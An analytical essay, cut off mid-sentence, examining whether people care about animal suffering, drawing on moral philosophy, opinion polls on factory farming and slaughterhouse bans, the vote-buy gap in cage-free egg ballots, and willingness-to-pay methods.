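# Do human values include concern for animal suffering, now or on reflection?

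## What the question asks

Philosophers have long argued about whether animals matter morally, and in recent decades psychologists and economists have tried to measure what everyone else thinks. According to *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022), the common view today is that animals matter morally, but far less than humans. It is much less clear how firmly people hold this view, and whether they would still hold it if they knew more and reasoned better.

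Suppose Anna loves her dog and would spend a month's wages on an operation for him. She thinks it is wrong to keep hens in cages, and says so when anyone asks. But every week she buys eggs from caged hens because they cost less. What does Anna value?

That question combines three others. Does she care at all about hens for their own sake? If so, how much weight does she give their interests when they conflict with those of people, including herself? And would her answers change if she learned more and thought harder?

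One can answer any of these questions and leave the others open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* sorts philosophers' views into three groups. In indirect theories, animals don't matter for their own sake. In direct but unequal theories, they do, but less than humans. In moral equality theories, they matter as much as humans. So two people can agree that hens matter for their own sake, yet one would only pay a few pence more per egg to get them out of cages, while the other would close the farms.

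Factory farms raise large numbers of animals in close confinement to produce cheap food. According to the same article, when someone points out that conditions there are at least as bad as in puppy mills, people usually reply that the farmed animals are "just animals". They may mean that these animals don't matter at all, or that they matter too little to outweigh cheap food, or they may only want to end the conversation. But puppies are just animals too, so this reply can't be the whole view of anyone who objects to puppy mills.

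Reflection could move Anna either way. She might visit a farm and find that she can't go on buying the eggs. She might read about the nervous systems of birds, decide that she had been imagining them as too much like people, and come to care less. Or she might keep her current view, with better reasons for it. We could be quite sure of what she thinks now and have no idea which of these would happen.

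### Status, sentience, weight and species

A being has *moral status* if its interests matter morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if we have some moral reason, however slight, not to let it suffer, for its own sake and not because of the effects on anyone else. Scratching a car may wrong its owner, but the car itself has no moral status because, as the chapter *Moral Status* explains, it has no interests that could be harmed.

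*Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The philosopher Robert C. Jones argues that the ethically important difference between a cat and a rock is that the cat can feel pain, not that it is alive. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, made the capacity to suffer the test of whether a being has moral status, that is, whether it counts morally, and many philosophers have followed him. But sentience and moral status are different ideas. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* points out that Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, knew that animals are sentient but denied them moral status. So convincing someone that hens feel pain may not convince them that hens have moral status.

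*Moral weight* is how much a being's interests count compared with another's similar interests. Suppose a woman and a pig have equally painful burns and there is only enough painkiller for one of them. If you think it makes no difference who gets it, you give their pain equal weight. If the same dose could treat ten pigs and you still give it to the woman, then, other things equal, you give a pig's pain less than a tenth of the weight of hers.

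The word "similar" is important in that definition. Most people would save a human from a fire before a rabbit, but this does not by itself prove that they give the rabbit less weight. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. Someone who agrees could save the human simply because the human has more to lose. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, adds the example of the green sea turtle, a solitary animal that does not look after its young. Humans suffer immensely from the loss of a child, and the turtle presumably does not. Someone could therefore hold that equal interests deserve equal weight while thinking that humans and turtles hardly ever have equal interests. Hopster warns that a survey would easily misclassify such a respondent.

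*Speciesism* is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s while campaigning in Oxford, and Singer made it famous by comparing the attitude to racism. Both men used it as an accusation. Hopster recommends separating the description from the verdict, because people disagree about whether speciesism is defensible, and here the word is only a description. In the case of the burns, treating the woman first because she is human is speciesist, but treating her first because her pain will last longer is not.

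Anna's devotion to her dog is weaker evidence than it seems of the moral status she gives him, because it could come from their relationship. Similarly, killing one's own child may be worse than killing a stranger's child because of the relationship, even though both children have the same moral status. A better test would be whether Anna would do more for a stranger's dog than for a stranger's pig that suffers just as much. If she would, species probably affects her concern.

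### For the animal's sake or for ours

Someone who opposes cruelty to hens may do so for the hens' sake or for the sake of people, and we should ask which. Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that human beings have duties only to human beings, and that anyone who believes he has a duty to a dog has confused a duty *regarding* the dog with a duty *toward* it. On this view, cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls our compassion for their suffering, and that compassion is useful to morality in our relations with other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes a lecture in which Kant said that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not fail in any duty to the dog, but damages his own humanity.

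This is *indirect* concern, and a cruder form of it is older than Kant's book. William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), used to illustrate DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, follow Tom Nero from tormenting animals to murder and execution. If the case against cruelty to animals relied only on this progression, it would fail if people who tormented animals turned out to treat other people well. Kant's mature position avoids this weakness. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, points out that in *The Metaphysics of Morals* a person owes this duty to himself, so torturing an animal is wrong even if nobody owns it and no third party suffers as a result.

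The animal's own interests still don't count in Kant's theory. Camenzind shows how this matters in practice. Kant condemned agonising experiments done out of mere curiosity. But if an experiment serves an important purpose and the researchers keep the pain to the necessary minimum, his theory doesn't require them to weigh the remaining pain against the human benefit. A utilitarian such as Singer would insist on that weighing, and might forbid the experiment.

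*Direct* concern is concern for the animal's own sake. We can test for it by asking whether someone's concern remains when the animal's suffering has no effect on people. For example, an automated farm might scald hens alive through a fault that nobody will ever discover, and that therefore never makes anyone less compassionate. If Anna thinks something bad is happening there, her concern is at least partly direct. Critics of Kant appeal to much the same reaction when they say that a person who sets a cat on fire wrongs the cat.

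Kahane and Caviola think that ordinary opinion is plainly not Kant's, partly because people are more reluctant to harm animals than to destroy objects. That reason seems weaker than they suggest. Kant would also have been more reluctant to harm a dog than to break a chair, since breaking chairs does little to weaken anyone's compassion. Their conclusion may well be right, but establishing it requires cases like the automated farm, where the two kinds of concern lead to different judgments. The same caution applies to evidence from shopping. If Anna switched to free-range eggs because she thought they tasted better, the hens would benefit, but we would not learn whether she cares about them.

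### Suffering and killing

Anna's objection to cages does not commit her to a view on slaughter, which she has not mentioned. Kant allowed people to kill animals if they did it quickly and painlessly, and to work them within their strength. Singer disagrees with Kant about nearly everything else here, but he also distinguishes pain from death. He holds that equal pains are equally bad whoever feels them, while the loss in death depends on how aware the being was of its existence over time and how good its life would have been. Tom Regan, the best-known defender of animal rights, disagrees with both of them. He holds that animals have a right to life and that painless slaughter violates it.

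The question is about concern for animal suffering, which is distinct from concern about animal death. Diet alone is a poor guide to concern for suffering. Someone who eats beef from a cow that lived well and died without distress may care a great deal about animal suffering and very little about animal death. Someone else may find the killing of animals repugnant but never have thought about how they live.

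### Saying, doing and reflecting

*Stated values* are what people say matters to them when asked. *Shown values* are what their purchases, votes, gifts and laws suggest matters to them. *Reflective values* are what they would think matters after learning the relevant facts and reasoning well. Anna's stated and shown values conflict, and the eggs she buys may not be better evidence of what she values than what she says.

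Economists have long inferred preferences from choices in this way, and *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) explains when this fails. A child's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla shows which flavour she prefers, but adults' choices also reflect impulse, inattention, passivity and misinformation. Four American companies began enrolling new employees in their pension plans automatically unless they opted out. Six months after joining the firm, between 25% and 43% of employees were enrolled under the old rule, and between 86% and 96% under the new one. Many employees went along with whatever happened if they did nothing, since it is hard to believe that so many had come to care more about their old age. A good deal of food shopping is probably just as passive.

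Their investment example, which puts weakness of will in numbers, also works for eggs. Suppose the better eggs cost Anna 4 at the till, and she values the good that buying them does, which comes later, at 6. She counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. On Sunday, planning Friday's shopping, she halves both figures and gets −2 + 3 = 1, so she resolves to buy the eggs. On Friday the cost is immediate and only the good is still to come, so the sum is −4 + 3 = −1 and she doesn't buy them. This happens every week. Her plans and her purchases show different preferences, and we need some further reason to call either of them her real preference.

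Social pressure also distorts what people say. When Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, surveyed American households, 15.6% said that low meat prices mattered more than the well-being of farm animals, but 67.5% said that the average American thinks so. Lusk and Norwood take this as a sign that people care less than they claim, because respondents attribute to others an opinion they would be embarrassed to admit. They may be right, though some respondents may just have a low opinion of other Americans. Rethink Priorities, in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, adds that when people are asked for support in the abstract, some tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes, and some use the answer to express a feeling. Social pressure affects conduct too. A guest who dislikes eating veal may eat it to avoid offending her host,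 in which case what she says about veal is a better guide to her values than what she eats.

Ignorance can make people's reflective values differ from both their stated opinions and their purchases. If Anna mistakenly believes that the hens live in the meadow pictured on the egg box, her purchase reflects that mistake rather than indifference to the hens. Her stated opinion may rest on mistakes too. Some ignorance is deliberate. Farmer's Weekly, in *Animal welfare*, reports on a survey in which Norwood and Lusk asked whether consumers really want to know how farmers raise animals, and it calls consciously avoiding information "wilful ignorance". If Anna avoids the facts because she suspects they would put her off eggs, her avoidance is some evidence that she cares.

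Anna's reflective values have a good claim to be her true ones, since they are free of the errors just described. But she doesn't hold them yet. They are a conjecture about what she would think under better conditions, and theorists disagree about which conditions are better and whether different ways of reflecting would lead to the same values. Reflective values are also hard to observe. Hopster notes that surveys tend to capture people's initial intuitions, when we may want the ones they would have after a long dialogue. Few people have considered the principles at stake, so a questionnaire that raises them may change the opinions it is supposed to record.

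### What people value and what is right

The question so far has been what people value or would value, which is descriptive. Whether they are right is a normative question. Hopster says that even if a great majority turned out to be speciesists, that would not be enough to make speciesism the correct ethical view. This seems right, since majorities have approved of terrible things.

The descriptive answer can still bear on the normative one in a few circumstances. Many philosophers treat widely shared moral intuitions as evidence. In a passage that Kahane and Caviola quote, McMahan grants them "some presumptive authority" unless we can explain them away as products of collective self-interest, factual error or some other discredited source. On that approach, finding that nearly everyone ranks humans above animals would lend the ranking some support, unless people turned out to rank them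 that way because they like cheap meat. Others think that what is good for people, or what is right, depends on what people would value under ideal reflection, so for them a discovery about reflective values is itself a discovery about ethics. People's values also matter to anyone who has to act on their behalf, and who may owe those values some deference even while thinking them mistaken. That could be a legislator or, in a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2004, a very powerful AI acting on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

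A moral view could be true without people coming to accept it on reflection. Even if Singer is right that equal pains deserve equal weight whatever the species, people who reasoned carefully might still disagree with him. They might lack the patience or the sympathy, or start from convictions that none of his arguments can change.

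## What people say in surveys

Between 2017 and 2025, the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, surveyed US adults six times about animal farming. Anthis and Ladak (2026) published all 7,165 participants' answers in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*. The institute has a stake in the results, since its stated mission is "expanding humanity's moral circle", according to Animal Charity Evaluators. To avoid hinting at the answers it hoped for, it left its name and any mention of advocacy out of the questionnaire.

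The first wave of the *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) covered 1,094 people. Among those with an opinion, 87% agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans. About half wanted to ban factory farming, nearly as many wanted to ban slaughterhouses, and a third wanted to ban all animal farming. But 75% said that the meat, dairy and eggs they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, and 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it.

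The support for bans surprised even the institute. Anthis had predicted, with 80% confidence, that between 15% and 42% would back a ban on slaughterhouses, and the result was 47%. In the 2021 wave Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, questioned 1,532 people and got similar answers:

| Share agreeing, among those with an opinion | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| I have some discomfort with the way the food industry uses animals | 69.6% | 74.6% |
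| I support a ban on factory farming | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| I support a ban on slaughterhouses | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| I support a ban on animal farming | 32.5% | 38.8% |

All four figures rose, but Ladak and Anthis found no statistically significant trend in overall opposition to animal farming between 2017 and 2021. The share of people who called factory farming one of the world's most important social issues fell between 2017 and 2019 and was no higher in 2020. Four years is a short time to look for moral change, and these figures are not good evidence that any happened.

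Seventy-five percent of respondents thought they were buying from humane farms. According to Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, factory farms hold 99% of American farmed animals, so most of these respondents must have been wrong, unless they had a very low standard of humane treatment. Respondents also thought better of their own shopping than of farming in general, since only 58% agreed that most farmed animals are well off. Many of those who were wrong object to cruelty and think that only other people's purchases pay for it.

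Other answers are hard to reconcile. With people who had no opinion included in the total, 43% of the sample wanted to ban slaughterhouses and 30% wanted to ban animal farming. So at least 13% wanted to ban slaughterhouses but didn't say they wanted to ban farming. It is unlikely that so many people were imagining farms that keep cows and hens for milk and eggs and let them all die of old age.

Ladak and Anthis (2021), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found that opposition to animal farming in the 2020 wave was higher among women, younger people and people on the political left, and much higher among vegetarians. College graduates were no more opposed than other people after adjusting for the other differences between groups. This is evidence against the idea that education alone makes people care more about animals, but it is weak because many degrees teach nothing about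 animals.

### Judging particular practices

People condemn farming more readily when they hear about one practice at a time. In 2025 Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, described standard farming methods to Americans and asked whether each was acceptable. Depending on the method, 71% to 85% called it unacceptable and 7% to 16% called it acceptable. They objected most often to battery cages for hens (85%), gestation crates (narrow stalls for pregnant sows, 84%), and the grinding of live male chicks that will never lay eggs (84%). Republicans and Democrats differed little, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 (very acceptable) to 5 (very unacceptable).

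People objected slightly less to methods of slaughter than to confinement. About 71% rejected killing pigs in gas chambers and 77% rejected shackling chickens to kill them, while at least 82% rejected each kind of confinement. The difference is small, and the chick grinder is an exception, but the pattern suggests that many people mind how farm animals live more than they mind that the animals are killed.

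Sentient's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices* reports on a Faunalytics poll of 1,049 people. Faunalytics sensibly titled the poll "Opinions on Farming Practices" so that it wouldn't attract only people with strong views. But such a poll can measure only so much. Hardly anyone likes the idea of a gas chamber, and respondents could call it unacceptable without committing to anything, because the question didn't include an alternative method or a price.

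Answers from other countries are similar. In Britain, Bryant Research found in 2022 that 74% to 96% of people rejected each practice it asked about, depending on the practice. In SAFE's New Zealand poll, *Public Opinion Snapshot* (2026), 88% agreed that animals should be free to go outside when they want. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* puts support for a ban on factory farming at 56% in Britain and 45% in the United States, which is close to the Sentience Institute's American figure.

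These polls come from Britain, New Zealand and the United States, which are rich, mostly English-speaking countries with about 5% of the world's population. The polls can't settle what *human* values are, because concern for animal suffering could be much weaker or much stronger among the other 95%.

Social Change Lab also found that people knew little about common farming practices, and that those who knew more were more opposed to them. This could be because learning the facts makes people care, or equally because people who already care learn the facts. A British poll of 2,050 adults in June 2026 separates these explanations a little better, because the pollsters supplied the facts. The Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *Attitudes Towards Industrial Farming* (2026) reports that respondents' views became more definite after the pollsters described farrowing crates, which confine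 a sow around the time she gives birth. However, a campaigning group commissioned the poll, and a pig farmers' association would probably have chosen different facts, such as how many piglets die when the sow rolls over on them.

Most of these polls have sponsors who want animals to be better off. Polls about laboratory animals, which have sponsors on both sides, show how much this can matter. PETA's *Public Opinion and Animal Sentience* cites a 2024 Morning Consult survey in which 80% of respondents agreed that the US government should commit to a plan to phase out experiments on animals. Ipsos' *Most Americans Support Vet-Supervised Animal Research* (2026) reports a poll commissioned by a group that defends such research. In that poll, only 25% said that biomedical research on animals is never acceptable, and 56% supported it for severe illnesses such as cancer.

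Both results may be accurate, which would mean that at least a third of Americans want a plan to end animal experiments and also support them for cancer research. Those views are consistent if the plan is slow enough, but each sponsor could quote only its own result.

Gallup, which has no obvious stake in the matter, has asked for 25 years whether medical testing on animals is morally acceptable or morally wrong. *Vegans are down animals are up* reports that the share calling it acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 47% in 2025. The question hardly changed, so its wording can't explain the fall. This is better evidence of growing concern than anything in the Sentience Institute's series, although it covers a use of animals that most people never pay for directly.

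### How animals rank among other concerns

People can sincerely object to battery cages and still consider them a low priority for government. In August 2024, researchers asked 2,074 US residents to rank reducing animal suffering against other policy issues, including healthcare and climate change. Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States* reports that it averaged 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, almost exactly the middle. In the first wave of the Sentience Institute's survey, 69% had agreed that factory farming is one of the most important social issues in the world today, but it is easier to agree with that when no other issues are listed. The ranking is the better guide to priorities, though an average in the middle could come from general indifference or from a minority who care intensely and a majority who hardly care.

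People also don't put animals first when they think about their diet. YouGov asked Americans who had never been vegetarian which reasons for giving up meat they found compelling. About 40% chose none. The most popular reasons were health (31%) and weight (20%), and no other reason reached 20%.

People don't seem to rank humans first because they think animals feel less. In a Sentience Institute survey, a large majority said that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do. In the Ipsos poll, 63% disagreed with testing medical treatments on humans instead of animals. The samples were different, but the majorities are large enough that many Americans must hold both opinions. They may think that humans have more at stake than pain, or that human pain counts for more.

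The 2024 survey also found a gap between people's own answers and the ones they expect from others, as Lusk and Norwood had. In it, 86% supported a federal law against cruelty to wild animals, but respondents guessed that only 62% of the public would. Faunalytics calls this *pluralistic ignorance*, meaning that people wrongly believe others don't share their view. Lusk and Norwood drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their gap, that people care less than they claim.

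If the first account is correct, the 86% is right and the 62% is a mistake, but if the second is correct, the 62% is nearer the truth. We can't tell which account is correct from a survey that asks only these two questions, because both predict the same answers. We would have to compare the answers with something other than an opinion, such as how people vote when such a law is on the ballot.

### Fish, octopuses and unpopular animals

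Most farm-animal polls are about pigs, cows and chickens, but polls that ask about fish find more concern than one might expect. In *Animal Welfare*, a set of US poll results, 73% of 617 respondents said that suffocating fish by removing them from water was not acceptable. That is within the range Faunalytics found for standard practices on land. However, respondents had only two options, and "suffocating" is a strong word for what most people would call catching a fish. The same people might not have objected if the question had said "landing" instead.

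For invertebrates, the best evidence concerns octopuses. In the 2024 survey that Faunalytics summarises, 69% of respondents supported state bans on octopus farming and 67% supported a federal ban, compared with 82% and 81% for bans on battery cages. That is high support for an invertebrate, but it may overstate people's concern, because the question described how the octopuses would be confined and killed, and few Americans would miss farmed octopus. Octopuses are also known for their intelligence, unlike shrimps and insects, so concern for octopuses may not extend to them.

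In the survey, some 61% of respondents were concerned about animals in research and 60% about animals in shows and rodeos, but only 30% about invasive wild animals. The capacity to suffer can't explain a gap that large, since the same rat could be a research animal in one question and an invasive animal in another. People seem to respond partly to an animal's role in their lives, and whether it is a victim or a nuisance, as well as to what it can feel.

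### Would Americans close the slaughterhouses?

Nearly half of Americans seem to support a ban on slaughterhouses, yet Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for charities and funders, cites an estimate that only about 1% are vegetarian. Almost nobody could eat meat without slaughterhouses, so either many people want the law to stop them from eating meat or the question was misleading.

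The answer about personal choice is also puzzling. Rethink Priorities points out that people who think nobody has the right to tell them whether to eat animals should not want to make eating them impossible. This is true of a ban on slaughterhouses, but less clearly true of a ban on factory farming, because someone could want all meat to come from pasture and still let each person decide whether to eat it.

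Two economists, Norwood and Murray, doubted the original result and repeated the survey in 2018. They also found 47% support for the ban. They suspected that some people didn't know what a slaughterhouse was, so they asked the ban's supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where workers turn livestock into meat, and that there would be no meat without them. Of these supporters, 27.1% said they had not. Excluding those people brought support down to 34%.

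This check is too easy to pass, as Rethink Priorities objects. People don't like admitting that they have just voted to ban something they didn't understand, and they can avoid it by answering yes, so the true share of confused respondents is probably higher. The check also removed people who hadn't known what they were voting to ban, without asking whether they still wanted the ban. Some of them may have, which might bias the result in the opposite direction.

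The results may also reflect *agreement bias*, the tendency to agree with whatever statement comes up. For nearly all the statements in the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey, agreeing meant taking the pro-animal side. Anthis worded them this way for clarity and admitted that it might have been a mistake. Later waves included reversed versions, such as "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses" (quoted in Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses*, 2026).

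Pairing a statement with its reverse helps researchers measure agreement bias, because the bias inflates agreement with both. Suppose that 40% of people support a ban and 60% oppose it, but one in ten on each side agrees with every statement. Then 46% will agree that they support the ban and 64% that they oppose it. These figures add up to 110%, and the extra 10 percentage points are the share of people who agree with everything.

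But agreement bias can't be the whole explanation. In 2017 only 33% agreed with a ban on animal farming, so at most a third of respondents could have agreed with every statement regardless of what it said.

Britton and Norwood (2022) distinguish a person's *ideal self*, who thinks, for example, that voting is a duty, from their *common self*, who may or may not have voted. The Sentience Institute always asked its questions in the same order, with early questions about eating less meat, discomfort with the food industry and the pain animals feel. Britton and Norwood suggested that these questions cue the ideal self, and that people then support the bans to avoid looking like hypocrites.

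To test this, they surveyed nearly 2,600 Americans in 2019, asked some about the bans first, and gave others unrelated questions in between. They found no convincing evidence for the hypothesis. This is perhaps less surprising because the original questionnaire also asked about personal choice before the bans, which should have prompted people to think of themselves rather differently.

Even if the hypothesis had been right, the ideal self's answers would not obviously be the distorted ones. If Anna supports a ban only after being reminded that hens feel pain, the reminder may have manipulated her, or it may have brought to mind something she believes but usually ignores. A pollster who wants to predict an election should worry about the reminder's effect, but someone who wants to know what Anna would value on reflection might prefer the answer she gives after it.

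Britton and Norwood found that spelling out the consequences changed people's answers. Some people saw the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and others saw it with "and will stop eating meat" added. By a rough count of part of the data, which Norwood could not confirm, 26% agreed with the short version and 18% with the long one, while the share who disagreed rose from 37% to 58%.

Much of the gap between the 26% and the Sentience Institute's 47% comes from the 37% of respondents who had no opinion. Leaving them out, as the institute does, gives 42% for the short version and 24% for the long one. So the short version roughly matches the original result, and the extra words nearly halve it. However, the long version asks two things at once, and a person who would vote for the ban might still be unwilling to promise to give up meat.

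Rethink Priorities ran the most direct test in 2022. It argues that repeating the original questionnaire can only show that the results are stable, and that measuring intelligence by hair length would also give stable results. So it changed the question, telling 700 Americans that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal and giving them an argument for each side. Supporters of the ban said that killing animals is wrong and that there is no humane way to kill them for meat. Opponents said that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that inhumane killing can be prevented without a ban. Half of the respondents also had to explain their answer.

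Support was 20.4% among respondents who only had to answer and 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer. These results are too uncertain to show that thinking about the question cuts support by more than half, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (11.0% to 34.7% and 4.3% to 14.0%). The figures depend on weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. Without weighting, support was 16.5% and 11.5%, or roughly 58 people and 40. The comparison is also a weak test of reflection, because the second group only had to type out a reason for a stranger.

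In a second, more precise survey, all 2,698 people had to explain their answers. It found 15.7% in favour (interval 13.0% to 18.8%), 67.7% against and the rest undecided. The questionnaire also contained many questions about rodent poison, which Rethink Priorities suspects may have made people more likely to side with the animals.

Leaving out the undecided, as the Sentience Institute does, raises these figures only a little, to 25% and 9% in the experiment and 19% in the larger survey, still far below 47%. The arguments themselves may be part of the reason. The argument for the ban relies on the claim that killing animals is wrong, which Singer and many other defenders of animals would not make in that form. The argument against it includes the claim that current practices are humane. A respondent who cares a great deal about suffering, believes that current practices are humane and has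 no objection to painless killing should oppose the ban. So the low support is better evidence of what Americans think about killing animals for food than of how much they care when animals suffer.

Survey results change when people are shown different arguments. The Sentience Institute's 2021 survey wave also asked people whether they leaned towards banning all animal farming and moving to plant-based and cultured foods, to reduce harm to humans and animals, or towards continuing to use animals, to provide the meat that consumers are used to. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 was the strongest support for the ban, the average was 4.12, above the midpoint of 3.5. This average isn't a reliable measure of support, because the case against the ban is weak and the case for it promises replacement foods. But Rethink Priorities' wording isn't neutral either, and no one has found a neutral wording,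 if one exists.

I wouldn't rely on any single figure to predict how Americans would vote on a real ban, but its opponents would certainly tell voters how it would affect their meals. Under those conditions, I estimate that roughly a tenth to a quarter of Americans would support it. Even a tenth is several times the share of vegetarians, so some meat eaters would apparently vote to ban the meat they eat, much as some people vote against cages and still buy eggs from caged hens.

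### Welfare, killing and cost

Faunalytics and Rethink Priorities both recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel, so differences in who they reached probably don't explain the gap between their results. On the same panel, 85% rejected battery cages and 16% wanted to close slaughterhouses. These answers are consistent if most people object to how farms treat animals but not to eating them. To them, "factory farm" sounds like a place where animals suffer, and "slaughterhouse" may too until someone explains it.

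Support also falls as reforms become more expensive for the respondent. In the 2024 survey, 90% wanted state laws giving pigs enough room to stand up, turn around and stretch their legs. About half of Americans tell pollsters they would ban factory farming, and far fewer would ban slaughterhouses after hearing both sides. But the most expensive reforms also go beyond suffering and end killing, so we can't tell from these figures whether the expense or the end to killing lowers support.

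Two questions from the Sentience Institute's first wave give some evidence of what people would choose if price were not a factor. Anthis told respondents about plant-based foods very similar to meat, dairy and eggs, and about real meat grown from animal cells without slaughter. Among respondents with an opinion, 56% would prefer to eat more of the plant-based foods and fewer animal-based ones if they cost the same, and 53% said the same of the cultured meat. Some of them may have been thinking of their health. The other 44% and 47% did not want to switch even at the same price, so price can't be the only thing that keeps them eating meat.

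## What people buy, vote for and put into law

People's shopping shows much less concern for farm animals than their survey answers do. Americans consume about 225 pounds of red meat and poultry per person a year, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that only 1% of Americans are vegetarian, which excludes people who call themselves vegetarian but also report eating meat.

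According to Giving USA's annual estimates, environmental and animal charities together receive under 4% of what Americans donate, and most of the animal charities' share goes to dog and cat shelters.

Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the industry's trade association, roughly seven times what they gave to environmental and animal charities combined. But as with Anna's dog, the spending may come from the owner's relationship with the pet, and much of it goes on food made from other animals. Cruelty laws are better evidence of concern for animals people have never met. Every American state makes serious cruelty a felony, and someone who doesn't own a dog can still want the police to stop a neighbour from beating his. Voters in several states have also banned cages for hens, though most of the eggs they bought came from caged hens.

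### Eighty percent of the cookie buyers

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, a measure to give farm animals enough room to stand up, turn around and stretch. Malone (2016) notes that 63.5% voted for it, at a time when less than 10% of the eggs sold in the state were cage-free or organic. Ten years later about 62% voted for a stricter law, Proposition 12. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matches the results in 18,837 precincts with sales records from shops. Cage-free eggs made up 15% of egg sales that year, on average 47 percentage points below the share of votes for Proposition 12.

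Economists use the term *vote-buy gap* for the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it. The gap could exist even if nobody buys what they voted to ban, because voters and buyers are not all the same people. Vegans who vote don't buy eggs, for example, and many people who buy eggs don't vote.

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same people shop and vote differently, using real food and real money. Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options. In the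 basic version of the experiment, about 80% of those who had just chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that when the ban left only the more expensive cookies, between 22% and 43% of the people who had earlier bought a cookie bought none, depending on the version of the experiment. Egg farmers fear a similar loss of sales, since a ban requires them to produce something that shoppers have already declined to pay for.

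### Ignorance, expression and shared burdens

When Lusk asked the public to explain the gap between votes and purchases, the most common answer was that shoppers don't realise their eggs come from caged hens. 59% of those who offered an explanation gave this one, according to WATTAgNet's *Why don't consumers buy the eggs that they voted for*. The experiment partly supports it, because clearer information about the eggs narrowed the gap. Even then, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the market share of the cage-free cookie. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who bought the snack without animal products, so ignorance could explain a little more than these figures suggest.

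People may also vote for bans to express themselves. A single vote almost never decides a state election, so a Californian can enjoy siding with the hens without giving anything up. If so, people should vote for bans more readily in large groups, where one vote matters less. But in the experiment the gap was larger in the small groups, where a vote had a fair chance of deciding the result. The expressive theory also doesn't easily explain why voters have mostly declined to close slaughterhouses, since a voter gives up no more by voting to close one than by voting against cages.

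Vukina and colleagues defend an explanation in which people who vote to ban caged eggs but still buy them are neither confused nor insincere. Suppose every dozen caged eggs sold in Anna's state bothers her as much as losing one cent, whoever buys them. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen, the average difference in California in 2018. Buying them would mean paying $1.37 to prevent something that bothers her as much as losing one cent, so she buys caged eggs. Now suppose 1,000 other shoppers each buy a dozen caged eggs too. A ban would cost her the same $1.37 but prevent all 1,001 purchases, which together bother her as much as losing $10.01. So she votes for the ban while still buying caged eggs.

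Let λ be how much one caged dozen bothers a person, p the extra price of a cage-free dozen, and N the number of other people buying caged eggs. She buys cage-free eggs if λ is greater than p, and votes for the ban if λ(1 + N) is greater than p. When N is in the millions, practically everyone who cares at all should vote yes. Taken literally, the model implies that the 38% who voted against Proposition 12 were wholly indifferent to hens. That is hard to believe, because some of them must have been thinking about what poorer families pay for eggs, or have disliked being told what to buy. The model also implies that a yes vote is very weak evidence of *how much* someone cares, since one cent was more than enough for Anna to vote yes.

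Paul and colleagues found little support for this explanation, because it too predicts a larger gap in larger groups. But their test is weaker than it looks. In the model the gap is proportional to N/(1 + N), where N now counts everyone who buys the caged product. If three people buy the caged-egg cookie in a group of five and thirty do in a group of fifty, this fraction rises only from 0.75 to 0.97, so the gap should be less than a third larger in the bigger group. Also, a ban in a laboratory doesn't free any hens if the eggs are already in the cookies. Still, the gap was smaller in larger groups, which counts against the model.

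Votes and sales in California don't settle the matter either. Vukina and colleagues found a larger gap between votes and sales in precincts where cage-free eggs carried a larger premium, as their model predicts. But a high premium discourages shoppers from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reasons for voting, and this alone would widen the gap. Vukina and colleagues concede that a single statewide vote can't test the effect of group size.

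Lusk is left with the possibility that people have more public-minded preferences when they vote and more selfish ones when they shop. He admits that this is not very satisfying. It restates the gap without showing which set of preferences to believe.

### Putting a price on concern

Economists measure concern for animals by *willingness to pay*, the most that someone would pay for a better outcome for them. People tend to give flattering answers when simply asked, so economists often run auctions. In a common design, people start with a dozen eggs from caged hens and bid to swap them for cage-free ones. The experimenter then draws a price at random. Everyone who bid at least that much makes the swap and pays the price drawn, and the rest keep the eggs they have. If the swap is worth 60 cents to Anna, she does best by bidding exactly that, because she may have to pay 90 cents if she bids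 a dollar, and may miss the chance to swap for 40 cents if she bids 30.

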